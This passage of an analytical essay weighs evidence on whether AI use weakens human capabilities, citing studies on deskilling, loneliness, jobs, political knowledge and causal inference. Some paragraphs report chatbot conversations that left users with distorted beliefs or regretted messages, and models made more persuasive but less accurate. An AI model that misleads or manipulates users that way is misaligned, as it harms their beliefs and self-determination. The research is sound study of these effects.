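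Course grades usually depend partly on how much work students hand in. The lower grades may therefore reflect less work, which is a change in functioning, as well as less learning, which would be a loss of capability. The mathematics scores from the two school trials are better evidence of capability. We can't tell from any of these averages how many students fell below a minimum or rose above one. In Maryland, researchers could look for students who fell below a minimum among those whose parents had not been to college, because their estimated losses were more than twice those of other students.

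### Practical reason

For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or in which people handed over moral judgments or personal decisions. Among severe cases, the potential for false beliefs was the most common, appearing in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software.

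The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, people seemed to have taken on distorted beliefs, in some cases conspiracy theories that they then acted on. In another 0.018 percent, people acted against their own values. Some sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret taking advice may not return to say so. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, even a rate of 0.076 percent would mean 76,000 conversations daily. To judge how bad that is, we would need to know how often friends, newspapers and horoscopes mislead people.

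Satisfaction was again a poor guide, since users gave the troubling conversations more approval than average.

The researchers define disempowerment by "outcomes, not capacities", so a woman who lets Claude write a public comment that misstates her views can be disempowered even though she could have written her own. They count a lost skill as disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. Someone with GPS loses no power by forgetting how to navigate by the stars, and the grandson could say the same about horseshoeing.

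Their category for severe dependence comes closer to measuring capability, because it describes users who cannot function without AI. Anyone in that condition would fall below every plausible minimum for practical reason. Such cases appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations, but a transcript can't show whether the user was coping better before starting to use Claude.

Taking AI away is a more direct way to find out what people can do without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centers where experienced doctors had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Before the centers introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients.

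This looks like a loss of capability, and the average detection rate fell below the 25 percent minimum that European guidelines had already set. That minimum applies to medical skill, which is not on Nussbaum's list, but patients' health depends on that skill whenever the AI is unavailable. When the AI is available, patients may be better off than before. UNDP cites research in which endoscopists and AI together diagnosed more accurately than either did alone.

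Researchers did not randomly assign the Polish doctors to use AI, and the centers carried out many more colonoscopies in the second period, so haste or fatigue could explain part of the fall. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, avoided this problem with a randomized experiment. They had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, while the others averaged 67 percent, and the assistant did not make them significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill people need to check an AI system's work. The experiment shows that people failed to acquire a skill in one short session, though they could presumably still learn it later.

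The evidence from programmers and doctors suggests that abilities can weaken when AI does the work. But none of these skills is practical reason itself, so a different study would be needed to show that people are becoming less able to run their lives.

### Affiliation

Short experiments suggest that AI companions can relieve loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) reports that talking to one helped about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a further study, people felt less lonely after using a companion daily for a week.

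The evidence over a longer period is less clear. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of topics. On average, participants ended the study slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less with other people. Those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it. However, participants chose how long to use it beyond a short daily minimum, so loneliness may have caused heavy use rather than the reverse. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so the average changes might have happened anyway.

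Feeling less lonely and seeing fewer people are both changes in functioning. A person could see fewer friends for a month without losing any of her capability for affiliation. To detect a loss of capability, researchers would need to check whether long-term users find it harder to make friends, settle quarrels or ask for help. In the Maryland trial, students who used the tutor were more likely than nonusers in the same classes to say they asked their instructors fewer questions, which hints at such a loss. But those students may have been shyer to begin with, and neither the trial nor the companion studies set a minimum for how much human contact a person needs.

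Viktor was happy for some of his company to be artificial, so he would count relief from loneliness as a gain in affiliation. Ruth, who wants relationships to be free and equal, might call it a gain in happiness and say affiliation hasn't changed.

### Control over one's environment

The evidence on work is mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used American payroll records to study jobs exposed to AI, meaning those where AI can do much of the work, such as software development and customer service. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022 relative to less exposed jobs, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked a survey of 25,000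 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. They found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than about 2 percent.

Both findings could be correct, since employers may stop hiring beginners without cutting the pay or hours of their current workers. Having a job is a functioning, but a shortage of first jobs also affects capability, because a young person who applies widely and gets no offers has less real opportunity to work. Neither study shows how many young people lack any decent option. AI can help beginners once they are hired, and UNDP notes that it improves new call center workers' performance more than that of experienced ones.

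The clearest political results concern what people know and believe. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* that 13 percent of eligible British voters had used chatbots for information about the 2024 election. In their randomized trials, people learned as much about political issues from a chatbot as from searching the internet. This is modest good news for an internal capability, the knowledge people need to take part in politics.

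Much depends on the chatbot's setup, though. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A party or company that trained a model to win arguments could therefore leave voters worse informed.

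These studies measured beliefs soon after a conversation. They did not measure whether citizens can find out why an official decision went against them, object to it and get it changed, which is what the grandmother thinks Norlanders have lost. UNDP asked about control over one's own life but recorded only how people felt. We therefore learn least from these studies about the capability at the center of the argument in Norland. AI might even be expanding that capability, for example by helping people write appeals they could not have written alone.

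### Did AI cause it?

Researchers who find that a capability has fallen still have to show that AI caused the decline. UNDP describes a decline that they could easily misattribute to AI. In many countries, young and old people used to be more satisfied with their lives than the middle-aged. About 10 to 15 years ago this began to change in some places, as despair among young people rose sharply. In a survey of internet users around the world between 2020 and 2024, the youngest adults had the worst mental well-being. Comparing 2010 with 2025 would show a serious decline over a period in which AI spread, but the decline began years before ChatGPT was released. UNDP mentions smartphones as a possible cause and calls the picture complex. AI in a broader sense may still have contributed, since it selects what people see on social media.

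A measured rise may also reflect a change in who is being measured. The Anthropic researchers found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May, around the time Anthropic released new models. They don't attribute the rise to any model. The finding came only from conversations that users had chosen to rate, and the kinds of people who rate conversations may have changed.

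The same difficulty affects gains. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes 6,000 Arizona middle school students who had access to an AI mathematics tutor called Goblins. Those who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less, but keener students may have practiced more. Teachers differ too. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that an instructor's choices about AI are related to who the instructor is and what the course covers. Random assignment solves this problem, so the Maryland trial deserves more weight than the Arizona study, despite having fewer students.

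Random assignment can show that AI caused a loss, but not that the loss differs from ordinary social problems. Students also learn less when they copy from a friend, and people have long had accountants do their taxes. Some fears about new tools have proved wrong. According to UNDP, mathematics achievement in the United States did not decline after calculators entered the classroom. Researchers need to compare AI with other kinds of help, as well as with no help, to find out what is special about it.

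Suppose Norland had drawn lots a generation ago to decide whether each town would get AI advisers, free human advisers or neither. The table gives the percentage of adults in each group of towns who can explain an official decision and object to it without help.

| Towns with | At the start | Twenty years later | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advisers | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Human advisers | 70 | 52 | 18 |
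| AI advisers | 70 | 45 | 25 |

Ten points of the fall are unrelated to advisers and might come from worse schools or more complicated laws. Another eight occur when anybody, human or machine, takes over the work. Only the last seven are specific to AI. The grandmother would exaggerate if she blamed AI for all 25 points, but her grandson would be wrong to say that the skill was dying out anyway. The people who can no longer object have lost the same thing whatever the cause, but the cause matters for choosing a remedy, since replacing AI advisers with human ones would recover only seven points.

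No country has run this experiment, but governments could collect similar data. A tax office that plans to use AI to decide appeals could introduce it in randomly chosen branches first. Researchers would record how many people in each area can explain a decision, how many object, and how many wrong decisions get reversed. They would need to test people both with and without AI, and again after some practice, to see how quickly weakened skills recover. They should set the minimum in advance and report how many people fall below it as well as the average.

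Comparing whole towns or branches is better than comparing individuals for measuring losses that people share. If a trial gives AI to half the people in a town and the council then closes for lack of members, the other half lose the council too, so comparing the two groups won't show the loss. Measurement also has to begin early, while there are still branches that don't use AI.
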